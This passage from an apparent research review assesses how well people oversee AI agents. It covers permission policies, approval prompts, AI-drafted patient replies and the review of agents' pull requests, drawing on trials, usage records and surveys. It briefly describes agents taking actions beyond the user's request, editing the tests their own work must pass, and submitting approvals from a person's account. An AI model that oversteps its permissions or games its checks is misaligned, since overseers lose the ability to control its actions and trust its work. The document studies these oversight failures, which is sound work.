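A written policy might spare people some of these decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

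One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an automatic reviewer that allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven excessive ones, to the user. The third group began by choosing a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules stopped the fewest excessive actions, 97 of 245, or about 40%. People who decided on every action stopped 60%, and those with the automatic reviewer stopped 54%. The difference between writing rules and deciding on every action remained statistically significant after correction, but the difference between writing rules and using the automatic reviewer did not.

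The rules were mostly not the cause. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which brought up a permission prompt, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions in those prompts. The people who decided on every action approved only 40%. Part of this gap probably arises because the most cautious people chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But that can't explain the whole result, since the overall count includes everything their rules blocked. Perhaps people who had just set rules felt they had already taken care of safety, but Yan's data can't show whether that is the reason.

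This fits the guide's warning, and defenders of familiar workflows could cite it as a case of beginners doing badly with a security control they had to learn. But the permission prompts were also new to many participants, who did better with those alone. Some of the "excessive" actions were ones a reasonable user might welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. No real money or data was at risk, and sessions lasted about eleven minutes, so people had no chance to learn from a bad rule.

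### The missing comparison

The results can't simply be lined up to find the safest control.

| What people judged | How common harm was | How many let it through |
|---|---|---|
| A message draft (Zhang and colleagues) | In every agent message | 48.0% preferred it or liked both |
| A command in a permission prompt (Anthropic) | Once per session | 86.4% approved it |
| A plain approval prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | In half of proposals | 55.0% of harmful proposals |
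| A prompt for every action (Yan) | In 7 of 18 actions | 40.3% of excessive actions |

The 48.0% can't usefully be compared with Anthropic's 86.4%, which would favor drafts, or with Yan's 40.3%, which would count against them, because the studies differed too much. The harms ranged from an oversharing Facebook post to a destructive command, and harm was far more common in some studies than in others. Zhang and colleagues were also the only ones to offer people a message of their own to choose instead.

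The central claim of the coworker strategy remains untested because none of these experiments put the same harmful proposals through both a familiar workflow and a purpose-built control. Zhang and colleagues did not test a permission prompt, and Anthropic did not test a pull request. Yan compared three whole designs, but all were purpose-built. Hossain and colleagues rightly held the proposals constant, but they tested only approval screens made for agents.

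### A trial that could settle it

A direct test could use people who answer customers' email for a living. For three weeks, an assistant would prepare their replies in a simulated company, and nothing would go out until they approved it. The researchers would randomly assign them to four groups:

| | Message and attachment only | Same, plus a record of the assistant's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Draft in an ordinary mail program | Group A | Group B |
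| Permission prompt | Group C | Group D |

The permission prompts would show the full message and attachment, so groups A and C would see the same information in different forms. A fifth group could get the kind of one-line prompt many products use now. The researchers would also run an automatic check on the same proposals.

Each participant would receive one harmful proposal among hundreds of harmless ones. It would contain the wrong recipient, a second sheet of private data, or a false number that participants could detect only by checking the assistant's sources. A random half of the participants would get it on the first day and the rest on the last. Giving each person only one avoids a problem in studies with many attacks, where anyone who catches the first will look harder for the next.

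To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsafe approvals from 80% to 70%, the trial would need about 290 people in each group, or twice as many to detect that difference separately on the first and last days. With four groups, the larger version would need about 2,300 people working for three weeks, compared with Anthropic's 1,053 for one session each. The researchers would also need to count the harmless replies each group rejected and measure how long the reviews took.

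If group A did better than group C on the first day, that would support the guide's claim that familiar forms need less learning. If the advantage disappeared by the last day, familiarity would help beginners but not people who use an assistant for months. If the record of sources made a much larger difference than the form, designers could focus on showing where the data came from rather than on choosing between drafts and prompts.

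A smaller version for programmers would be easier to run. Researchers could give experienced reviewers the same diff, containing a planted fault, either on a pull request page or in a Claude Code permission prompt.

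## Usage records: what happens to AI drafts and agent pull requests

Nobody seems to have run a trial like this, but hospitals and software projects keep records of what people do with AI drafts and agents' pull requests. The records cover far more decisions than any experiment, and the people making them had real patients or software to protect. The main weakness is that nobody planted known errors, so a researcher can count how often people sent, edited or rejected the AI's work but usually can't tell how often those decisions were right.

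### Draft replies to patients

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and since about 2023 several health systems have had a language model draft the replies. The clinician sees the draft below the patient's message and chooses between "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". Nothing reaches the patient until the clinician sends it. This is the best-documented case of AI drafts that a person must send. It is also a favourable case for the argument from familiarity, because clinicians had answered such messages for years.

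*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of these drafts. Sixteen were simulations, and the other seven took place in working clinics, all using GPT-4 inside the same medical records software. Clinicians used 12% of drafts at one site, 20% at another and 17.5% at a third, where the rate rose to 35.8% in a follow-up. Nurses joined only for the follow-up, so the increase may reflect who was using the drafts rather than growing trust in them.

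At the third site, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If that figure and the 17.5% are both shares of all drafts, they made more than minor changes to about 85% of the drafts they used. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, counted 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. They also found that clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use.

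The drafts did not clearly save time. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, which covered 10,679 replies, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. Another study found no change in reading or writing time, though clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. The extra reading time is mildly encouraging for safety, since people who approve drafts unread should save time. But the physicians may just have had more text to read, because in every study that compared lengths, the model wrote more than the clinicians did.

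*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) uses audit logs from 75 staff at a New York health system. Their overall use rate was 19.4%, rising from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its instructions to the model. Replies went out 6.76% faster. However, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so an unused draft is not necessarily one that a clinician read and rejected. For example, if clinicians answered 20 of 100 messages and used the drafts for ten of them, the use rate would be 10% of drafts but 50% of replies.

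In July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth presented a much larger analysis, covering 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. They compared AI drafts with what clinicians write. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions, or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require her to adjust her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

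That physician used ordinary clinical skill to catch an omission, which is harder to catch than a false statement. The case is a good example of how existing skill can carry over to reviewing an AI draft. But it is a single case that the researchers chose to illustrate the problem, and their analysis doesn't show how often physicians missed such omissions. They also left measuring actual editing time to future work.

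### What discarding and editing show

These clinicians discarded most drafts and rewrote parts of the rest, so at least some of them were reading the drafts. This is evidence of the engagement that the coworker strategy needs, but it doesn't show that the clinicians caught the dangerous errors.

In one of the simulated studies, about 7% of GPT-4's draft messages to cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 drafts with the same share of dangerous ones, and its clinicians use 200, or 20%. At that rate, they might avoid all 70 dangerous drafts. If they chose without regard to danger, they would use about 14 of them. If the dangerous drafts read well, so that clinicians were twice as likely to pick them as the others, they would use about 26.

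The amount of editing has the same problem, because a clinician can cut two paragraphs and an overly friendly greeting but leave a wrong dose. More reassuringly, Hu and colleagues describe one study in which physicians kept the pleasantries and changed the substance. In another, clinicians' choices about which drafts to use agreed closely with automatic quality scores, but those scores mostly measure wording, such as readability and overlap with other text, and have little to do with whether the advice is safe.

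Some errors are also too rare to affect a use rate. One simulated study tested messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, some of which a parent or other adult had written. The model recognised 76% of the adults. In fewer than 1% of cases, its draft revealed confidential information that nobody had asked for. This problem resembles that of the developer's spreadsheet, because the draft could be medically correct but go to the wrong reader, and a clinician who checked only the medical content would send it.

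Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of its permission prompts, but that doesn't necessarily mean people judge drafts more critically than commands. Most of the commands were probably fine, while many of the drafts were not. Refusing a command also holds up work the programmer asked for, whereas a clinician who discards a draft can write the reply themselves, as they did before.

That makes the hospital evidence less reassuring for the future. GPT-4 is an old model, and clinicians had to read its drafts closely because so many needed work. With a better model, they will presumably use more drafts and edit them less, and they will have less reason to look for the errors that remain. In the experiment with 300 people, many preferred a well-worded message that disclosed things they had left out of their own.

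### Who reviews an agent's pull request

GitHub records who opened each pull request, who commented on it and whether anyone merged it. Much of the research uses AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. Most of the requests in these studies date from the first eight months of 2025. The studies share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had collected its own.

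*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset, all from projects with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 20,621 (61.4%). Only AI reviewers commented on another 7,625. People took part in reviewing the remaining 5,350 (15.9%).

A few projects heavily influence these totals. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 33,596 requests and reports that one repository accounted for 8,913 of them and 22 repositories for half. Someone who has an agent open thousands of requests in one project may not intend them as a checkpoint.

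Duma and colleagues therefore also looked only at repositories that had requests from both agents and people. There the difference nearly disappears.

| | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Only people reviewed it | 552 | 920 |
| People and AI reviewed it | 2,344 | 798 |
| **Any human reviewer** | **2,896 (30.1%)** | **1,718 (30.8%)** |
| Only AI reviewed it | 3,939 (41.0%) | 1,932 (34.7%) |
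| No recorded review | 2,781 (28.9%) | 1,924 (34.5%) |

Each percentage in bold is the sum of the two rows above it divided by the total. That is 552 + 2,344 = 2,896 of 9,616 agent requests, and 920 + 798 = 1,718 of 5,574 human requests. Subtracting these repositories from the full set leaves 23,980 agent requests. About 74% of those had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 10%.

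The 61.4% figure therefore mostly reflects how certain projects use agents. In projects that already handle pull requests from people, members review agents' requests about as often as people's. This supports the idea that the habits of an existing workflow carry over to agents' work. Those habits can be weak, however, since about 70% of each group's requests had no recorded human reviewer.

### What people write in their reviews

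The reviews differed much more in content than in frequency. Duma and colleagues sorted people's comments using text rules, which agreed with manual labels on 96.5% of 800 comments. They found that 25.9% of human comments on agent pull requests steered an agent, for example by telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests.

The rest were mostly what the researchers call human review, which made up 65.5% of human comments on agent requests and 93.6% of those on human requests. Dividing these review comments by the number of requests that had a human reviewer gives about 1.4 per agent request and 2.4 per human request. People reviewed both kinds of request equally often, but wrote about 40% fewer direct review comments on each agent request they reviewed. The researchers did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the requests, which could explain some of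 the difference.

Steering can be part of a careful review. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failing test has noticed that it fails, and giving an order may be quicker than explaining the problem to a colleague. But a person can also steer an agent through an entire pull request by passing on error messages, without asking whether the project should accept the change. The "human review" category includes comments such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks", because the researchers could not reliably separate them from substantive criticism.

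Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, also raise the question of whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. They traced the pull requests of 2,860 repositories and, for each one, identified who took part in reviewing the merged pull requests. The table shows the averages.

| Who reviewed it | Agent requests | Human requests |
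|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is the author, the developer who started it counts as an independent reviewer, and independent review covers 40.1% + 4.6% + 20.8% = 65.5% of agent requests, against 48.0% of human ones. If the agent is a tool, the developer is checking their own work, and independent review covers only 25.4% of agent requests. The same records can therefore show that agents have made independent review either more common or much rarer.

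The coworker strategy takes the first view, since it treats the assistant as a colleague whose work the operator checks. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, because the operator didn't write the code and can look at it afresh. But the operator also asked for the change and wants it finished, while a reviewer on a human team usually hasn't spent hours trying to get the code to work.

### Which changes go unreviewed

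Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that merged some pull requests without review, nobody had reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (reorganisations of code that should not alter what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human requests, the unreviewed share ranged only from 8% to 14% across types of change. The researchers think teams choose which agent changes to review based on how risky they seem.

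Sorting by risk is sensible when people have too much to review, and habituation alone would not produce it. The judgment about tests seems doubtful, though. A wrong test can pass faulty code for years, and reviewers rely on passing tests when they decide how closely to read everything else. Test code can also do damage as soon as it runs, so an attacker who knew that teams skip test changes could easily hide malicious code there.

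Deployment files, which control how software is built and released, carry similar risks. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in two datasets. About 4.5% of the agents' requests changed both the application and its deployment files. Between 43% and 56% of these, depending on the dataset, were merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. An agent that edits the automated checks along with the code may be changing the tests its own work has to pass.

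It isn't clear whether people take more care when they see deployment files. In one dataset, the rate of outside review rose from 47.5% for ordinary agent changes to 53.1% for these mixed ones, but in the other it fell from 52.5% to 36.2%. For human authors, the rate hardly changed.

Soualhi and Suleiman also give a reason to doubt that people review agents' pull requests as often as each other's. Among requests from outside contributors, who have no right to merge their own work, people reviewed 63.6% of those by agents and 82.7% of those by humans. Duma and colleagues did not separate outside contributors from project members, so their near-equal totals could hide a similar gap.

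The gap may have narrowed since. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the human rate of about 14%. The 12% figure is much lower than the average in the table above because it counts all requests together, while the average covers the whole period and gives small projects the same weight as large ones. The decline suggests that many teams merged agents' work unchecked at first and later brought it into their normal process.

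### The effect of volume

When an agent opens more requests than people can read carefully, either a queue forms or each request gets less attention.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs of both. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent requests in AIDev, for a total of 11,429 reviews, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines dropped from 1.01 to 0.79. Yet the median time between when a request was opened and when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

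Habituation, a growing backlog, or well-founded trust in improving agents could explain this. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload. The requests stayed about the same size, and approval of human requests in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone. The researchers also argue that people with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely, whereas these reviewers commented less.

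The argument about comments is weak, because comments depend on what a reviewer found as well as how hard they looked. If agents made fewer mistakes in July than in January, an equally careful reviewer would have less to write. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, which they would need to decide between these explanations. Reviewers also varied a lot around the average, with 52% becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so.

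Agarwal and colleagues consider their trend the opposite of this one. Both findings could be right, since a team can start reviewing pull requests that it used to merge unread while each reviewer reads less closely than before. The two studies also cover mostly different months. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, and most of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found came later.

Other research also suggests that agents add to the work of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and found growing pressure from contributions, with a merge rate for one-time contributors about 18% lower than they estimated it would otherwise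 have been. If that estimate is right, overloaded projects may be protecting themselves partly by turning strangers away, including people who wrote their own code.

The hospital drafts raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Drafting replies to messages that need none gives clinicians more to look at without helping anyone. An operator can avoid some of this by having the assistant draft only on request, as it does when the operator forwards each message by hand.

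### Merge rates and security flaws

If review works as a safety check, people should reject bad pull requests more often than good ones, but merge rates alone can't show whether they do. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared agent pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. Project members merged 127 of the 281 requests (45.2%) on which only AI reviewers had commented, and 804 of the 1,176 (68.4%) on which only people had commented.

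Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should support people rather than replace them. That may be good advice, but these figures show only a correlation. People tend to comment on requests that interest them, so a request with only automated comments may be one that no maintainer wanted. They also found that most of the abandoned requests in the AI-only group had received mainly unhelpful comments, but they did not check the merged requests, which may have received equally bad ones. A lower merge rate could also be safer if the rejected requests were the faulty ones.

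Security-related requests provide a better test. Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 of them in AIDev by searching for keywords and checking the results by hand. Of the 1,130 that were no longer open, project members had rejected 435, or 38.5%. Overall, people merged security-related requests less often than other requests and took longer over them, which the researchers interpret as closer scrutiny. For Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, however, the merge rate was slightly higher for security-related requests than for the rest.

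Closer scrutiny should catch more flaws. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, ran an automatic scanner on the code before and after each of 675 security-related agent requests. In 104 of them, or 15.4%, the agent had introduced at least one weakness that the scanner recognised, such as a way to make the program run an attacker's commands. Their published percentages work out to the following counts:

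| | Scanner found a new weakness | Scanner found none | Share with a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 51 | 303 | 14.4% |
| Rejected | 29 | 190 | 13.2% |
| Still open | 24 | 78 | 23.5% |

Of the pull requests that people had either merged or rejected, they merged 64% of those with a detected weakness (51 of 80) and 61% of those without one (303 of 493). The 64% is the closest these records come to an unsafe approval rate. If review had filtered out these weaknesses, the first rate should be far lower than the second. Reviewers apparently were cautious about security changes in general but did not reject the flawed ones more often.

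This is worrying, but less so than it may look. Scanners raise false alarms, and a reviewer may have correctly judged a flagged line harmless in that program. People rejected many requests for reasons unrelated to quality, such as inactivity or missing tests. The high share among open requests might mean reviewers were hesitating over the flawed ones. Agents have also improved a great deal since 2025 and may now introduce fewer such flaws.

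Even so, the result suggests a simple improvement. Reviewers' familiarity with pull requests did not make up for the lack of scan results. The scanner found these weaknesses without human help, so projects could run one on every agent pull request and show reviewers the findings before they decide. GitHub's automatic checks for its own agent do something like this.

### Silent reading and borrowed accounts

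A maintainer can read every line of a pull request, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. In the records, this looks the same as merging it unread, so Duma and colleagues count pull requests without comments as unreviewed. They warn that a lack of comments does not prove there was no oversight. People may also have discussed a change in a chat or a meeting. The true rate of human review is therefore probably higher than the recorded one, perhaps much higher in small projects, where one person has nobody to write comments for.

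Records can also show more review than took place. A reviewer can write "lgtm" without reading anything, and an account's activity doesn't always come from its owner. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case at Manji's own company, a London financial software startup that was preparing for a security audit. The company required approval from someone other than the author, and all 263 non-bot merges into the main version of the code from 3 October to 16 October 2026 met this requirement. But 71 of them (27%) met it only through an approval that an agent had submitted from Manji's account.

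GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji. In some cases an agent was passing on his decision, and in others he had left the decision to the agent. He didn't record which, so even he can't say how many of the 71 changes a person had judged. This is one small company, and other teams may rarely work this way. But the larger studies identify people mainly by their accounts, so they would have counted approvals like these as human participation.

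At Manji's company, no agent had its own account. Under the coworker strategy, an assistant never logs in as its operator. That rule would have prevented this confusion, as long as the agents also had no access to people's accounts. Separate accounts would show that Manji approved a change, but not whether he had read it first.

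## Surveys and interviews: how reviewers say they judge an agent's work

Nobody could tell from GitHub's records which approvals from Manji's account were his own decisions, but he could say that some of them were. Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask reviewers how much they trust an agent's work and what they do when they are unsure about it, though people don't always do what they say.

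### The same questions about people and agents

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests generated mainly by AI. Each person answered matched questions about those requests and about requests written by people, so differences in how strict reviewers are overall can't explain a difference between one person's two answers.

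At the start of a review, 64.9% of respondents trusted an AI request less than a human one, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI request more. Before approving, 61.1% wanted more evidence for AI requests than for human ones. The survey also asked what they would do if part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time. The share who would block approval until someone settled the question rose from 19.4% for a human request to 43.9% for an AI request, while the share who would approve and note the doubt fell from 19.8% to 5.5%.

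A reviewer could use the same skills to hold work to a higher standard, so these answers don't by themselves refute OpenClaw Secure Implementation's claim that competence transfers. The checks people said they would keep or change are more useful evidence.

| What respondents said | Human request | AI request |
|---|---|---|
| The person's knowledge of that part of the project affects my trust | 72.5% | 44.1% |
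| I ask the person to clarify difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| I trust the author's reasoning (or AI output that passes tests) | 52.6% | 15.0% |
| I run or inspect the tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| I rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| I pause if tests are missing or weak | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| I pause if I can't follow the logic | 44.8% | 46.4% |
| I pause if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

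Reviewers had nearly the same technical reasons to pause over human and agent work, and they used about three methods to check difficult logic in both cases. The cues they stopped using for agents were mostly social. For human requests, 77.9% said the author's track record affected their trust, more than chose any other cue. A good record suggests that a human author understood the change and will help if it breaks, but an agent's record is weaker evidence of either.

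So respondents considered the person who had prompted the agent instead. That person's expertise mattered to 57.5% of them, while the AI tool's reputation mattered to only 32.3%. But the drop in requests for clarification suggests that the prompter was a weak substitute for an author, since a prompter can accept responsibility for code without being able to explain it.

Respondents were also more likely to run or inspect the tests in an AI request than in a human one, but less likely to say that tests were what usually satisfied them (23.8%, compared with 41.0% for human requests). Most said they had to reason through the critical cases themselves. This makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests, since a test can repeat the mistake in the code it checks. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Reviewers like this one would give little weight to the reasons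 the guide has the assistant attach.

This is a problem for the two-member organization the guide recommends, where the developer knows who owns the change but can't ask anyone else to explain it.

### How far to believe the contrast

Respondents saw the human version of each question first, with the AI version on the same page, and were told that the survey was comparing the two. This encourages people to give different answers. However, respondents who only wanted to sound strict would probably also have claimed to pause more often over missing tests, and they didn't, so the pattern across the questions is more convincing than the size of any one gap.

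Some of the wording also differed. The question about knowledge of the project referred to the author in one version and the prompter in the other, which may explain part of that drop.

Singh and colleagues' experiment found no clear effect from labeling code as AI-written. Rahman and colleagues think this is compatible with their survey results, because a label changes one fact about a piece of code, while their respondents were thinking of whole situations in which a familiar author was missing. This explanation is plausible but untested. They also interpret people's worries about ownership as a response to "understanding and ownership debt", the accumulation of code that no person can explain or maintain, but the survey did not measure it.

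*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a second paper from the same survey, covers particular kinds of change. It uses the same 239 people's answers, so it adds detail but not independent confirmation. Rahman and colleagues asked how willing people would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automatic tests. For refactorings, 52.3% were likely to accept human work and 19.7% were likely to accept AI work. For security-sensitive code, the shares were 8.4% and 5.4%. The gaps may overstate the effect of authorship, since the AI version of the question asked specifically about additional human explanation.

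Respondents were more relaxed about new tests, with 61.5% likely to accept an agent's tests without asking for more. This is consistent with the records in which teams often merged agents' test changes without review, but less consistent with the same respondents' doubts about whether tests prove anything.

Only 19.2% of respondents said they used the same criteria for humans and AI when deciding whether to begin a review. But of those who gave substantive written answers about how they communicate, about a quarter described similar standards or easy communication, usually where a trusted person was responsible for the work. One explained that a person submits every pull request at their workplace, so "the human is responsible in the same way". Existing review habits may therefore carry over well when an agent works for a colleague the reviewer knows.

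These findings all concern attitudes. Someone who distrusts agents may catch more faults or may turn down more good work, and the survey doesn't show which. Blocking a request when in doubt also won't protect a project from a harmful change that looks fine to the reviewer.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents about reviewing code and approving an agent's actions. The researchers received 583 submissions in August and September 2026 and discarded nearly two thirds as incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable.

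About half the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the less careful code reviewers. The difference was small enough to be chance.

This is the closest any of these surveys comes to comparing how the same person uses a familiar workflow and a purpose-built control. It suggests that people who are careful with one aren't necessarily careful with the other. It doesn't show that people are generally careless with prompts, because respondents had to admit to only one kind of action out of seven to be counted. Connecting to the internet or to outside tools was the kind people most often waved through, at 36%, while the figure for reading passwords and other sensitive files was 21%. Some of those approvals may also have been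 sensible, such as when the agent was repeating a harmless command.

People who inspected diffs were less casual about approving four of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another explanation may be that cautious people read both diffs and prompts.

If programmers do pay more attention to code than to commands, a designer has a reason to turn as many decisions as possible into code review. But many commands, such as one that reads a password, change no code, so the designer would have to control those some other way.

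Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who use agents heavily in ways the adjustment didn't capture may still both hear about more problems and approve actions faster. Even so, the result suggests that a warning or a training course may not be enough to make people review more carefully.

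Only 7% said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code in roughly the same way as other pull requests, which agrees with Rahman and colleagues' findings. Yet half agreed that they sometimes approved generated code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. That is hard to reconcile with the large share of Rahman's respondents who would block a request over one unverified part. Perhaps people answer more strictly when asked about principle than when asked what they sometimes do on a busy day.

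Wu and colleagues end with four hypotheses that their survey could not test. One is that the demands of supervision lead people to approve code they don't understand, rather than the reverse. Another is that people review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session, which would fit the drop in refusals among Anthropic's testers.

### What people say about permission prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. People could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

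One interviewee said that careful reading "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and read none of the code the agent produced. Still, most said they checked some requests more carefully: 76.6% did so when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% when the request was unexpected. Many also considered whether a request fitted the task. That is a sensible way to catch an agent that has strayed from the task, but it protects less against an attacker who can make a harmful step look like part of the job.

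In the survey, 73.0% of respondents claimed to fully understand what their agents did, but almost half the interviewees described only a partial understanding or none. An interviewer can ask what someone means by "understand", which isn't possible with a tick box. The survey answers were also not entirely consistent with each other. While 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, so at least 24 people reported paying close attention but did not report reading carefully.

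Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check on the 47.7% who said they read carefully, although it tested a different group. Its testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If 47.7% of them read carefully and made all the refusals, those careful readers still approved more than 70% of the dangerous commands they saw. Either careful reading catches much less than people assume, or fewer people read carefully than say they do.

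Reviewing finished work was more popular than reading prompts, and 73.9% of respondents said they manually checked an agent's changes. This supports the idea that people prefer to judge results, but they may like reviewing finished work because they can do it later or skip it when they are in a hurry.

### Old skills and new shortcuts

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) has the most direct description of developers applying their existing review skills to an agent's work. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. One said of going through an agent's diff file by file, "It's how I review others' code". Another, working with old and tangled code, checked an agent's changes "more stringently than if it was a person".

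The interviews covered four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Hardly any of the developers watched their agents run. Dhanorkar and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. The developers put much more effort into planning and into reviewing results, but only the second closely resembles reviewing an ordinary pull request.

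The reviewers took shortcuts to get through all the work. They skimmed, assumed the agent had followed its plan, and took passing tests as proof that the code was right. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, though he admitted that he wasn't qualified to judge Go code.

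His case shows that someone can follow a familiar workflow without the skill it depends on. He knew how to review a pull request, and he followed every step. But a team would normally ask someone who knew Go to review a colleague's Go code, whereas an agent can write in languages its operator can't judge. The guide's argument holds only if operators limit the assistant to work they could already review themselves.

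Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews are over a year old. The interviews are good evidence that experienced people take these shortcuts, but they can't show how common the shortcuts are or how many faults get past review.

### A check from medicine

Doctors and nurses, who have long experience of reading clinical documents, offer a comparison from outside software. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 health professionals at a Romanian hospital and its university between January and March 2026. Of these, 56 used generative AI at least weekly for documents such as referral letters and discharge summaries. Most used ChatGPT, so they were checking a chatbot's text before putting it in the record, rather than supervising an agent with its own account.

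On average, the regular users said they checked 70.3% of AI outputs line by line. Each person counts equally in this average, so the share of all documents that received a full check may differ. Someone who produced fifty letters a week and checked half of them would have the same weight as someone who produced two and checked both.

Of these users, 64.3% had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who had reported checking 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for the rest. People who trusted the output more reported checking less of it. This is roughly what we would expect if people adjust their checking to experience, but the survey can't show which came first, because people who check more will also find more errors.

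The unchecked 30% may reflect judgment rather than carelessness. An experienced doctor might read a drug dose closely and skim a polite closing paragraph. Stoiacovici and colleagues say their data can't distinguish this from complacency. They also point out that readers can't tell from a fluent summary alone whether something is missing, so they have to compare it with the patient's record. Even the outputs that people read line by line may therefore omit something important.

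In another occupation, people with the relevant skill and a serious reason to use it say they don't always do so. The survey had no matching question about documents colleagues drafted, which might get even less attention.

### Why the accounts are stricter than the records

People say they review agents' work more strictly, but the records show little evidence of this. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind, and they wrote fewer direct review comments on the agents' pull requests.

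Some of the difference comes from who answered. Rahman and colleagues wrote to 516 developers who had each posted at least one review comment in a project with agents' pull requests, so that list left out anyone who merged agents' work without ever commenting. They also recruited through other established projects and LinkedIn, but people who volunteer for a survey about code review probably care about it more than most. The questions were also about what people do when they review a request, while the records include thousands of requests that nobody reviewed, so there can be a few strict reviewers and still be many unreviewed requests.

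The dates differ too. Most of the records come from 2025, and human review of agents' requests had become much more common by February 2026.

Careful review may also go unrecorded on GitHub. When Rahman and colleagues asked people to rank eight review activities by the time they took, running the code moved up for AI requests, from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91, and writing feedback moved down, from 5.25 to 6.06. GitHub records written feedback but not tests that a reviewer runs locally. A reviewer who ran more code and wrote less feedback would therefore look less thorough in the records while doing more checking. This could explain why people write fewer comments on agents' requests, but less careful reading could also explain it.

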